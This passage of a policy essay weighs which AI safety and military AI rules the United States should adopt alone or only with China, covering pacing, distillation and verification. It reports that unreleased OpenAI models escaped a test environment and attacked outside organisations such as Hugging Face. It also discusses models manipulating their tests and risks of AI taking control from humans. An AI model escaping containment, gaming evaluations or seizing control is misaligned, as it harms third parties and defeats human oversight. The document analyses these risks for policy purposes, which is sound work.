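Requiring a person to approve each shot, by contrast, can weaken a defence. Suppose a base detects a swarm of drones 3 kilometres away, flying at 50 metres per second, which leaves 60 seconds to stop them. An operator who needs 10 seconds to check and approve each shot can approve six, while a machine that needs one second per shot can fire sixty times. If every shot hits, both can stop five drones, but if forty arrive, 34 get past the operator and none get past the machine. The operator could approve all forty shots at once, but then nobody would be checking whether one of the targets is a friendly aircraft.

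How much the rule hurts the United States depends on how fast the enemy is. The United States loses little by waiting for human approval if the enemy also waits, but it may lose the base if the enemy doesn't. An attacking drone that needs permission also cannot strike if the enemy jams its radio link. A rule can therefore fail the question about dependence even though its benefit, fewer mistaken killings, does not depend on the enemy.

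The directive already exempts weapons that defend a crewed ship or base against sudden or overwhelming attacks from the senior review, provided an operator supervises them. There is now pressure to go further. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* reports that some American defence leaders have said the country may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting guidance and wrote that the speed of war and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, also quotes an official who insists that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

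On June 5, 2026, Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the order as part of a push to adopt AI faster while keeping it controllable. The deadline passed in early September, and it is not publicly clear whether a new version is in force. On September 30, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command's planners received the memo two months later.

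Hegseth has also resisted limits set by AI suppliers. Anthropic wanted a contract that barred the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons, but he said the company must allow any use the Pentagon deemed lawful, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). The current government does not want a strict limit of this kind on its merits.

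Washington has also promoted milder principles abroad. In February 2023 it proposed the nonbinding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Countries that endorse it agree to use military AI in line with international law, with human oversight and with someone accountable. The first draft included the pledge on human control of nuclear weapons, but the version that countries endorsed that November left it out. Camp and Bachman count 55 endorsers by April 2025. The endorsers include Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, but not China or Russia.

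China prefers to discuss the subject at the United Nations, where it has said it would support a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. In a 2022 paper for those talks, it defined them very narrowly, as weapons that, among other things, are lethal, act without human involvement from start to finish and cannot be switched off. Few armies would want such a weapon. US definitions have problems too, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating them instead of replacing them.

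The declaration passes the test because it requires so little. American forces would want reliable, accountable weapons anyway, and a Chinese signature would not reveal what software was in a Chinese drone. But American interest in such statements has faded. In February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries at a conference on military AI in Spain backed a new set of principles, but the United States and China did not. The understanding Bessent described in November, that humans must take part in major military decisions, would probably not cover most drone strikes.

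### Security, testing and incident reports

Among rules for frontier developers, the United States has the strongest case for requiring protection of model weights from theft even if China does not. A thief who copies the weights gets the model without paying to train it and can remove its safeguards. Security costs money and slows research by restricting which researchers can see each other's work, but it also protects the American lead.

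Weight security is a weak subject for an invitation to China, though. MacCarthy and Schonander note that almost all Chinese models are open source. Anyone can download them, so there is little to steal. Better security for any weights that China does keep secret would help the United States by keeping criminals out, but it would also keep out American spies.

Testing models for biological and cyber misuse also prevents harm at home. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, cites research in which models available today designed working virus genomes and did better than human virologists on questions about laboratory problems. Advance knowledge of a model's cyber abilities helps defenders prepare. When Anthropic held back its Mythos model, it set up Project Glasswing to help other organisations protect their systems against the attacks the model made possible. By July, the project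 had grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries.

But part of the benefit depends on China. If an American company blocks dangerous biology questions and a Chinese model that anyone can download answers them just as well, a terrorist will use the Chinese model. The American safeguard therefore works only for the months before Chinese models catch up. The tests keep more of their value, because hospitals and network defenders can learn from them what attacks to expect, whichever country's model the attacker uses. So the United States would want a testing rule even if China had none, but would also have a strong reason to ask China for one.

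Incident reporting is less of a burden. In July 2026 several of OpenAI's unreleased models broke out of a closed test environment and attacked outside organisations, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic later reported similar but less serious incidents. Other companies need to know about such failures in case their own models do the same. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced that month, would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including those involving models used only inside the company. Another bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would also cover internal models that can greatly speed up AI research without being asked to.

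A report written within 72 hours may be wrong, and a detailed one could help a rival or a hacker. Confidential reports to the government reduce the second risk. None of this depends on China, although China would be a useful second source of warnings.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testers usually see a model shortly before its release, whereas an embedded evaluator works inside the company and can watch how it trains its models and uses them internally, and check whether it keeps its safety promises. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), committed his company on September 12 to giving such evaluators access much like an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks and called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same day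 to match the commitment.

Amodei claimed that, under a coordinated strategy of pacing that starts with evaluators, developers could do vital safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". The claim is about the whole strategy, not evaluators specifically. If every frontier developer slows down together, none loses customers to the others, a protection that a company acting alone does not have.

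Even so, evaluators alone should be a small burden, because they don't stop anyone from training or selling a model. The main commercial worry is leaks. AI companies fear that evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals, according to a Reuters report published by CNA, *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. A company can reduce that risk with contracts and background checks, but not remove it.

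Anthropic followed through in October. It gave six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, company laptops, office space and access similar to that of its own risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can ask it to remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture, and METR can tell the public that it has done so.

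Not every evaluator is so independent. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic first named Accenture, a consulting firm that already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. An evaluator that wants to keep a client is less likely to embarrass it. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

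OpenAI has matched Anthropic only in part. On November 16 it signed agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo, for example, is placing a team of six in the company for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements are welcome but fall short of Altman's pledge, since the assessors get only some of the resources that employees have.

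This was a small reciprocal unilateral measure between two companies. Anthropic acted first, and OpenAI promised to match it but did less than it had promised. Anthropic still benefits from having outsiders check its work, so OpenAI's shortfall did not make Anthropic's decision a mistake.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes a law with five elements. The United States would want three of them, risk assessments, testing with audits, and embedded evaluators, even if China had no AI rules. The other two would slow the growth of AI capabilities and are covered in the next section.

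### The Institute for Progress list

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether AI will soon automate most AI research, and whether that would be dangerous. So they look for policies that would be cheap or useful even if that automation never happened. They also want to avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage, slowing the spread of existing AI, or creating a regulator that someone could misuse. Their "low-regret" policies are mainly meant to be safe if we are wrong about AI, while the sorting test is meant to identify rules that are safe if we are wrong about China.

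The United States would want most of the measures on their list even if China adopted none. They want Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, at least $84 million a year so that the government can judge AI risks for itself. They also want more spending on defences against cyberattacks and disease, shared guidelines for protecting model weights, and legal protection for employees who report dangers. Better disease surveillance would save American lives in a natural outbreak, and it works equally well if the virus was made with an American or Chinese AI model.

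The case for Fist and colleagues' proposal that companies publish more about how AI progress happens is less clear, because Chinese developers would read it too. They argue that leading companies in both countries probably already know the industry's general technical trends. They would let companies withhold recent breakthroughs, and they do not want a law that forces disclosure of the science. With those limits, the proposal seems unlikely to help Chinese developers much.

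Tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment are meant to give the United States an advantage, so anyone who thinks they work would adopt them even if China had none. But they fail premise 2, because the United States would lose if China copied them by restricting something that American companies need. It therefore makes no sense to present them as an invitation for China to do the same. A government that announced them in the same speech as a safety measure would also make its invitation to match that measure harder to believe.

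Other items are worth little unless China eventually takes part. Research on ways to verify an AI agreement, for example, is mainly useful if there is an agreement. It still belongs on a low-regret list because it costs little and could help the United States decide whether to seek one.

### Would testing rules hold American companies back?

Opponents say that even modest rules help China. In a Paris speech in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could paralyse AI development and would hurt leaders such as the United States most. Fist and colleagues concede that, without an international agreement, regulations could put American companies at a disadvantage, particularly against Chinese competitors.

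Some evidence comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic publishes long reports, called system cards, on the risks of each new model. In an essay that Glenn Lockwood quotes in his notes, Amodei admits that preparing these reports before release takes substantial effort that the company could have spent on commercial advantage. In November he added that Anthropic had at times given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead to stay true to its mission. He is not a neutral source, since the admission makes his company look principled, but it is also what one would expect, because careful testing uses skilled people and computing power.

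Government action can cost much more. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added safeguards, on June 9, 2026. Three days later the government ordered the company to restrict foreign access, and Anthropic withdrew the model from the public. The government later lifted the restriction on Fable 5. Because this was an export-control order, it does not show what a testing rule would cost, but it does show that officials can take a finished product off the market within days. That is a reason to write down in advance what a company must do to pass a test.

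How much a required test slows a company down depends on what the company may do while the test runs. Suppose a company finishes a new model every eight weeks and each one needs two weeks of testing. If its researchers can work on the next model during the test, every release comes two weeks late, but the delay doesn't grow, even after five years. If all training has to stop during the test, each model takes ten weeks instead of eight, and the company falls about ten weeks behind in the first year alone. A rule that stops training therefore slows American progress and gives China time it could use, while a rule that lets work continue only delays American products slightly.

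Sheehan observes that mandatory testing has not dramatically slowed Chinese companies. This is some evidence that American companies could bear a well-designed rule, although the Chinese tests cover different things.

A fixed cost hurts small companies most. A million-dollar test could ruin a start-up but is trivial for a company with billions in revenue. A commentary on the legal site Lawfare adds that many state and federal bills treat AI as if it won't change, so their definitions may not fit later models. Both are good arguments about how to write a rule. Lawmakers can limit a rule to the most capable models, which few companies can afford to build, and can require regular revision, as Trump did for the autonomous-weapons directive. If a rule stayed expensive after those changes, the United States might not want it if China had no such rule.

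The table sorts the rules as they would look in their cheaper forms.

| Rule | Prevents harm from US systems? | Costs US advantage? | Depends on China? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human control of nuclear use | Yes | Very little | No | Keep whatever China does |
| Testing and review of autonomous weapons | Yes | Some delay | No | Keep whatever China does |
| Human approval of every shot | Yes | Little against a slow enemy, a lot against a fast one | Yes, through its cost | Only if rivals do the same, except where speed doesn't matter |
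| Principles of the Political Declaration | Yes, if armies follow them | Very little | No | Keep, but expect little from a Chinese signature |
| Protecting model weights | Yes, from stolen models | Money and slower research, but it protects the lead | No | Adopt alone; an invitation adds little |
| Testing for biological and cyber misuse | Yes | A short delay if training can continue | Partly, because of Chinese open models | Adopt alone and press China to match |
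| Incident reporting | Yes | Little if reports are confidential | No | Adopt alone and invite China |
| Embedded evaluators | Yes | Little, apart from the risk of leaks | No | Adopt alone and invite China |

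## How far could the United States slow AI development alone before China caught up?

Most of the rules in the previous section reduce the United States' technical lead only a little, but pacing, or slowing the improvement of frontier AI, uses it up. If American companies take six extra months to reach some level of capability and Chinese companies don't, the American lead shrinks by six months. So premise 1 of the "even if China cheats" argument, that the policy is worth having even if China does nothing, can hold for pacing only up to some number of months of delay.

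In a passage quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Amodei accepts that democracies can slow their AI companies only by as much as those companies are ahead of authoritarian rivals. If American companies slow by more than that, he writes, Chinese projects will pull ahead. If China kept going at its old speed, a seven-month lead would allow a seven-month delay. But some of China's progress comes from diffusion, meaning what a follower gains from the leader's work, and a slower leader gives it less to gain. How far the United States could slow alone therefore depends on how far behind China is and on how much of China's speed comes from American work.

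### How far behind is China?

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since 2023 an American model has always held the top score, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

Other estimates are close to this. The Chinese company DeepSeek said its V4 model was about three to six months behind the frontier, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The UK's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese open models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025, NDTV reported. The gap may be growing again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests it could reach nine months, because Chinese companies are losing access to American chips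 and the outputs of American models.

These figures compare models that the public can use. An analysis in the newsletter ChinaTalk uses a lag of six to seven months, but its author would add about two more because Anthropic and OpenAI often hold back their best models for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. The variation over time matters at least as much as the average, because a slowdown planned around a seven-month lead would be too long if it began when the lead was four months.

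### How much does China gain from American work?

The best-known channel is distillation, in which a developer asks a stronger model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. In September 2026, three US security agencies said that six Chinese companies had made millions of requests to American models for this purpose since at least late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). Anthropic counted more than 180 million messages from five Chinese firms in five months, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. The article also describes an experiment that shows why distillation is attractive. DeepSeek raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6 to 45.8 percent by training it on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's own strongest model.

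Distillation is only one of the benefits of being second, so ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", which is what cyclists do when they ride behind another rider to avoid the wind. A company that waits a few months can buy the same training data for much less and use methods that others have already shown to work. It can also hire people who know the methods, or steal the model. Ideas spread even when the organizations that developed them publish little. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

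According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress has estimated how much distillation narrows the American lead. The top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have risen with computing power in the past, that advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. The institute used limited evidence from distillation experiments to estimate that distillation lets Chinese companies recover about 6.5 of those months. That leaves a lead of 6.5 months, close to Epoch's measurement. ChinaTalk's author thinks other forms of drafting help China a little more, and concludes that it would be 13 to 14 months behind without distillation or other drafting.

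The agreement with the measured lag is encouraging, but the evidence is limited. Saif Khan has also estimated that the gap could almost double without distillation, but his estimate is probably not independent, because he co-wrote the institute's low-regret recommendations.

Others dispute how much China copies. Moonshot says its Kimi K3 model improved because of changes to its architecture, not distillation. The Asia Society notes that researchers in China publish more than 40 percent of the world's AI papers, and doubts that most Chinese advances come from theft or distillation. Both the Asia Society and the institute may be right, because a country could develop most of its AI by itself and still owe its last six months of progress to copying.

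### What would giving up compute cost?

The institute's figures also give a rough estimate of the delay from using less compute. If 16 times the compute puts a company 13 months ahead, each of the four doublings adds 3.25 months. American companies that gave up half their compute would therefore fall about 3.25 months behind where they would otherwise have been. That delay would not grow as long as their remaining compute kept growing at the old rate.

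How much of the lead would survive depends on distillation. Without it, the lead after the cut would be 9.75 months. Chinese companies might still recover 6.5 of those months through distillation, but that is pessimistic, because they would have less to copy as they got closer to the frontier. The last column of this table instead assumes that they recover half of whatever the lead would have been without distillation.

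| Compute the US gives up | Progress lost | Lead left if distillation still recovers up to 6.5 months | Lead left if distillation recovers half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 3.25 months | 3.25 months | 4.9 months |
| Three quarters | 6.5 months | None | 3.25 months |
| Seven eighths | 9.75 months | None | 1.6 months |

ChinaTalk expects limits on compute to reduce the US lead substantially but probably not eliminate it. Both columns of the table are consistent with this for a cut of half. For a cut of three quarters, whether it holds depends on an untested assumption. The whole table also relies on the historical relation between compute and capability, which might not hold once AI systems do most of the research.

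### What happens if the leader stops?

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan models a leader and a follower. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives the follower two sources of progress:

follower's speed = own research + *δ* × gap

The gap is the distance between the two countries' best models, and *δ* (delta) is the share of that gap that diffusion closes each month. In the full model, a country's own research speeds up as compute grows and as AI gets better at research. Gan also works through a simpler version that holds the pace of that research constant.

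Suppose the gap is six units, where one unit is what the United States normally achieves in a month. China is keeping pace at one unit a month, with 0.2 coming from its own research and 0.8 from diffusion. Diffusion therefore closes a fraction *δ* of the gap each month equal to 0.8/6, or about 13 percent. If the United States stops, China still covers one unit in the first month or so. By the time the gap is down to three units, diffusion supplies only 0.4 units a month, and China's speed has dropped to 0.6. Near the end, China has almost nothing left to copy and advances about 0.2 units a month. Closing a six-month gap therefore takes about 12 months.

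Gan's main scenario also has China starting six months behind and catching up in 12 months. He took both figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and worked out what mix of research and diffusion would fit them. In the full model, diffusion has to supply 81 percent of China's initial progress. That share depends on the group's two judgements, so it would be a mistake to cite it as a measurement of Chinese copying. With the same six-month lag, China would catch up in 7.6 months if the diffusion share were 41 percent, and in six months if there were no diffusion.

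The Institute for Progress's figures suggest that China would take between 6.5 and 13 months to catch up with a halted United States, a range that includes Gan's 12 months. If China would be 13 months behind without copying, it should take about 13 months to reach today's American level by its own efforts. The lower figure is China's current gap, which copying has already reduced to 6.5 months.

A government is more likely to slow its companies than to stop them. In the simple version of the model, China never overtakes a leader that moves at least as fast as China's own research, and the gap settles at the difference between those two speeds divided by *δ*. If the United States drops to half speed, the gap shrinks from six units to 2.25, and China also slows to half speed because it has less to copy. *America First*, a Substack essay, raises this possibility, suggesting that pacing American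 models might slow both countries without a treaty, but its author admits that this is speculation.

China would still end up closer. If the United States then had to stop altogether, for example because of an accident, China could catch up in about seven months instead of 12.

Gan calculates that the leader, which normally spends half its compute on improving capabilities, could cut that share to 0.86 percent without the follower passing it. This result assumes a very weak follower. At the same capability and date, the follower's research goes 13 percent as fast as the leader's would at full speed, as if it had only 1.7 percent of the leader's compute. The Institute for Progress credits Chinese companies with one sixteenth, or 6.25 percent. Using that figure in Gan's formula raises the minimum share to about 3.1 percent. A leader that stays just above the minimum still ends up with almost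 no time to react if something goes wrong.

### Delaying releases instead

Companies could also test each new model for longer before releasing it. According to ChinaTalk, American regulation is heading this way. This is not pacing, because capabilities inside the companies would grow as fast as before. If drafting saves China six months and American companies hold their models back for an extra six months, Chinese companies lose about six months of new models to learn from. The real gap might stay the same or widen.

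The model above shows how the American lead could widen. Suppose that China can learn only from public models, and that American companies stop releasing models for six months and then resume at the old pace, with every later release delayed by six months. During the stop, China closes about 70 percent of the gap with the best public American model. After releases resume, that gap slowly grows back to six months. But the American companies' internal models are now six months further ahead of their public ones than before, so their true lead over China approaches a year. Theft and departing employees would reduce that lead.

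The policy would look like a failure for much of the first year because Chinese models would seem nearly level with American ones. Officials who judged by public rankings might cancel it just before the gap widened again. American companies would also lose sales, although ChinaTalk suggests that not all those customers would move to Chinese suppliers.

Release delays also don't address the dangers from models that companies haven't released. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were unreleased, so a longer wait before release would not have prevented the attack.

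### The AI Futures Project's proposals

In August 2026, after more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies had signed an open letter about pacing, the forecasters spent about a week working out how the United States could do it alone. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offers four options, which it calls tentative:

1. The government temporarily stops companies from improving frontier models, for example by making them use all their compute to serve customers.
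2. Companies must use at least 70 percent of their compute for customers and 25 percent for safety research that they publish. That leaves 5 percent for improving capabilities.
3. Companies may use AI in their own AI research only if it finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months.
4. Outside assessors estimate each company's risk of causing a catastrophe, and the government sets a maximum, such as 1 percent a month.

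The group would start with the simplest option, then adopt either the second or the third, and work towards the fourth. It considers the risk limit the best policy if a government implements it well, because companies would then gain by using safer methods and not just by going slower. The risk limit is also the easiest option to abuse, because an assessor's judgement is harder to check than a share of compute. The group is confident that strong pacing should begin by the time AI can fully automate coding. Its members' median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030.

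To illustrate the benefit, the group imagines that, at full speed, AI would take 18 months to go from automating coding to outperforming top human experts at virtually all mental work. It assumes a 75 percent chance that AI irreversibly takes control from humans if nobody slows down. It thinks the United States could use the fourth option to cut that chance to about 40 percent and still stay ahead of China.

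The group offers these numbers only as an example, and the case for pacing depends heavily on them. If the full-speed risk were 10 percent and pacing reduced it in the same proportion, the risk would fall by less than five percentage points. That reduction might not be worth an increased chance that China takes the lead.

Under the group's plan, the United States would adjust its limit to what China does. If China adopted similar rules, Washington could tighten its own. If China sped up, Washington could relax them. This makes the policy conditional, but on how capable Chinese AI is and not on whether China keeps a promise. China could not gain by signing something and breaking it, although it could still gain by hiding how advanced its models were. (The next section discusses how the United States might find out.)

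The group puts the raw American lead at four to eight months and thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. It therefore expects the United States to gain at most a year or so by slowing down alone, while an agreement could gain years or even decades. It also argues that racing may not preserve the lead. American companies are far from able to keep out a determined foreign government, so China might steal a superhuman model soon after one of them built it. If the companies used a slowdown to improve security, they might have a larger lead when it mattered most.

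Gan tested versions of these policies against a rival that races throughout. His results are much less favourable to two of them.

| US policy while China races | Chance of global catastrophe if the first country to finish ends the danger | Chance if both programmes run to completion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full speed | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 94% |
| 5% of compute for capabilities, 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
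| Only older models do AI research | 87% | 97% |
| Monthly limit on risk | 97% | 99% |

The last two policies reduce the risk from American AI from 75 percent to 68 and 65 percent if the danger from China is left out. But in the middle column they make the world less safe than a race does. Both slow development mostly in the late stages, when AI is already very capable, which lets a Chinese programme with weaker safety research catch up at the most dangerous time. Fixed shares of compute spread the delay more evenly.

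The AI Futures Project wants the delay to come late, when smarter AI systems can help with safety research and each extra month is worth more. That is a good reason if no rival is close behind. Gan assumes a rival that never slows and a risk limit that stays fixed as the rival approaches, whereas the group would loosen its limit. His result therefore supports writing that loosening into the rule from the start, so that officials don't have to improvise it during a crisis.

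The table's middle column assumes that the first country to finish the race ends the danger from the other, perhaps by a defensive intervention. Without that assumption, a 12-month American pause reduces the risk only from 99 percent to 94 percent, because an unsafe Chinese programme still runs to the end. If China also adopts half of the safety progress that the United States makes, the risk after the pause falls to 47 percent. Much of the benefit of a pause could therefore come from safety research spreading to China, even though the spread of capabilities limits how long the United States can pause.

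### Is pacing a gift to China?

Critics of pacing want to protect the US lead. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts" (80,000 Hours, *China's AI runs on American chips*). ChinaTalk's *AI Race* argues that the United States must at least stay ahead to prevent a shift in global power.

Amodei agrees with the critics about a lot. In November he repeated that stopping or pausing AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and he wants to keep export controls on chips. His proposed law would slow capabilities in two ways, by setting speed limits to prevent AI from taking over all the work of building its successors and by pacing the frontier in general. In September he wrote that an extra year or two before AI reached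 critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. By the AI Futures Project's estimates, the US lead over China would allow roughly one of those years, but the second would require China's cooperation.

In the half-speed example, China ends up with weaker AI than it would otherwise have had, but with a smaller gap to the United States. Whether pacing is a concession to China therefore depends on the risk in question. It should reduce the threat a Chinese model could pose to American hospitals or power grids, but it may shift the military balance toward China.

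The critics rarely explain how much of a lead would be enough. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States should be, and nobody had a clear answer. If a larger lead is always better, no lead will ever be large enough to justify slowing down. She thinks Americans also count Chinese strengths that matter little in frontier AI development. For instance, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States but lacks the advanced chips to use that power.

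That is a fair reply to people who think China is about to win, but it does not remove the risk. The 12-month estimate assumes that the United States notices when China is getting close and resumes at once. If it took two months to recognise the danger, two for officials to act and one for companies to restart training, only seven of the 12 months would be safe to use, or just one if China did not depend on diffusion at all. A slowdown of a few weeks would be safe on any of these estimates, but one of several months would need close monitoring of Chinese models and a plan for ending it, and a full year would leave no margin for error.

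### Would blocking distillation help?

American companies and officials are trying to make copying harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. The safeguards may also reduce its revenue by 5 to 7 percent, and it expects attackers to find ways around them. Even when a model's reasoning is hidden, a customer who uses it to write software can still see each action it takes and check whether the code works.

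The government is restricting compute too. Its November rule on remote access to advanced chips covers data centres abroad that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies. Rented compute makes up nearly a quarter of China's supply and smuggled chips another fifth, according to Institute for Progress estimates in Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that, according to a person familiar with Moonshot's operations, the company's major releases could go from about six months apart to more than a year apart if it lost all access to overseas compute. Anthropic has claimed that stopping both distillation and evasion of chip controls might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

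A larger lead would give the United States more room to slow down. In Gan's scenario, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the time China needs to catch a halted leader from 12 months to 14.9. Supporters of pacing also say that an American slowdown would slow China, but that is true only to the extent that China is copying the United States. Blocking distillation more thoroughly would therefore make China's pace depend less on America's.

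The outcome then depends on how fast China can move by itself, and the estimates disagree. In the simple example based on Gan's scenario, China's own research goes at only a fifth of the normal American pace, so the United States could drop to half speed and still extend its lead. In the Institute for Progress's calculation, China without distillation would be 13 months behind but would move at the normal American pace, provided its compute keeps growing as fast as American compute. A United States at half speed would then lose half a month of its lead every month and have none left after 26 months.

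Evidence from the next year or two may help decide between them. Gan's weak follower looks realistic if Chinese models keep falling further behind, while the institute's picture looks more plausible if the gap widens to about a year and then stops growing. It will be hard to separate the effects of the chip controls from those of the measures against distillation, because both arrived at the same time.

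Chinese companies may also respond by doing more research of their own. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, has banned his company's AI lab from distilling other companies' models. One report said he wanted to avoid angering the White House, but a Chinese outlet paraphrased him as saying that distillation could keep closing the gap but would hardly let China get ahead, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*. That view is consistent with Gan's equation, in which diffusion stops when the gap closes. If American restrictions push more Chinese labs to give up distillation, the US lead will widen now, but the United States will have less room to slow down safely later.

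## What still has to be verified?

The United States can adopt a policy without proof of Chinese compliance if the policy is better than doing nothing even when the United States acts alone. It can keep humans in charge of its nuclear weapons, test its own models and put evaluators inside its own companies without sending inspectors to China. For these policies, Washington would need verification only to learn whether it was also getting the added benefit of China doing the same.

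Pacing, by contrast, requires Washington to know what Chinese models can do, both when it chooses the strength of a slowdown and for as long as the slowdown lasts. China could interfere with this by hiding its progress, even without breaking any promise. If the United States wants a stronger slowdown than would be best if it acted alone, it also needs some reason to think China will do its part. In the earlier example, where strength ranged from 0 to 3, every ten percentage points of confidence in China justified increasing the strength by 0.2.

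The United States can get some of this information without China's permission. American testers can download Chinese open models and measure them, although this reveals nothing about models that China keeps secret. Satellites can photograph large data centres and the power lines that feed them, and spies can recruit engineers. Chip counts give a rough idea of what a hidden programme could train, and the Institute for Progress wants the Commerce Department to track sales of American chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) classes methods that a country can use by itself as "national technical means", an old arms-control term. The paper's other methods require the rival to admit inspectors or accept special rules about its chips.

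### "We can't verify"

Ronald Reagan often said "trust, but verify" about Soviet promises. In September 2026 David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, said on Fox News that with China "we don't have trust and we can't verify", according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). He concluded that a slowdown would hand China the victory.

The R Street Institute argues that AI research that obeys a treaty looks the same as research that breaks it. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that the same model can do legal work, write scam emails and help with biology within a day, "with no inspectable change in inventory". They think hours of chip use, model weights and engineering talent are what matter, and that nobody can inspect or cap them. They also expect a treaty to bind only the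 United States, because American courts would enforce it and the Chinese Communist Party would not.

This is a strong argument against a cap on training or a ban on certain research, but a weak one against a testing rule that the United States wants anyway. R Street does not object to voluntary norms, dialogue or crisis channels.

Dodge and Hochberg's remedy also needs a kind of verification. They want to deny China advanced chips, including "the chips already in the wild", and officials cannot do that without finding out where chips go. Dodge and Hochberg admit that the present controls let some chips through. An embargo with gaps can still slow China down, but gaps in a pause could be disastrous, so a pause needs much better tracking. Both policies need the same sort of tracking, though, so the United States has a reason to improve it whether or not it ever signs an agreement.

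One of R Street's two historical warnings is about a country openly leaving an agreement. In 1922 the main naval powers agreed to limit their battleships. Japan left the system in 1934, after the other navies had spent years planning their fleets around the limits. Because Japan left openly, better inspections would not have helped. The other navies needed a plan for returning to unrestricted building, and any conditional policy needs a similar plan.

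Wagman makes a more moderate claim. Her condition for restraint is confidence that the other side is restrained too. That condition applies to the deep pause in the payoff table but not to policies that are worth adopting even if the other side does not. She thinks perfect verification is impossible, and would settle for making cheating detectable and harmful enough to the cheater that it stops being attractive. Her pact would list warning signs in advance and require certain work to slow or stop when they appear. The signs include AI doing a fast-growing share of AI research, models trying harder to manipulate their tests, and unusual jumps in chip use. A foreign government might detect a jump in chip use from outside, but it could learn about the other two signs only from people inside the companies. Wagman concedes that evaluators who satisfy one government will not automatically satisfy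 its rival.

### What else inspectors see

A country that intends to comply with an agreement could make verification easier by letting inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that countries seldom do this because inspectors who can see whether a country is cheating can often also see other things, such as where its defences are weak.

In their model, one country may arm in secret and another tries to watch it. A deal has to satisfy two requirements:

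- The chance of detecting a violation must be high enough that cheating does not pay.
- Inspections must not reveal so much that the inspecting country would do better by exploiting what it learned than by keeping the deal.

The first requirement sets a minimum level of openness and the second sets a maximum. If the minimum is above the maximum, no deal is possible, even if both countries would gain from one. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed only whether a country was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

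Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use them to help overthrow it. The inspections therefore never reassured the United States, which invaded in 2003. If China refused to let inspectors into a data centre, that would likewise be weak evidence of cheating, because a government that was complying might also refuse.

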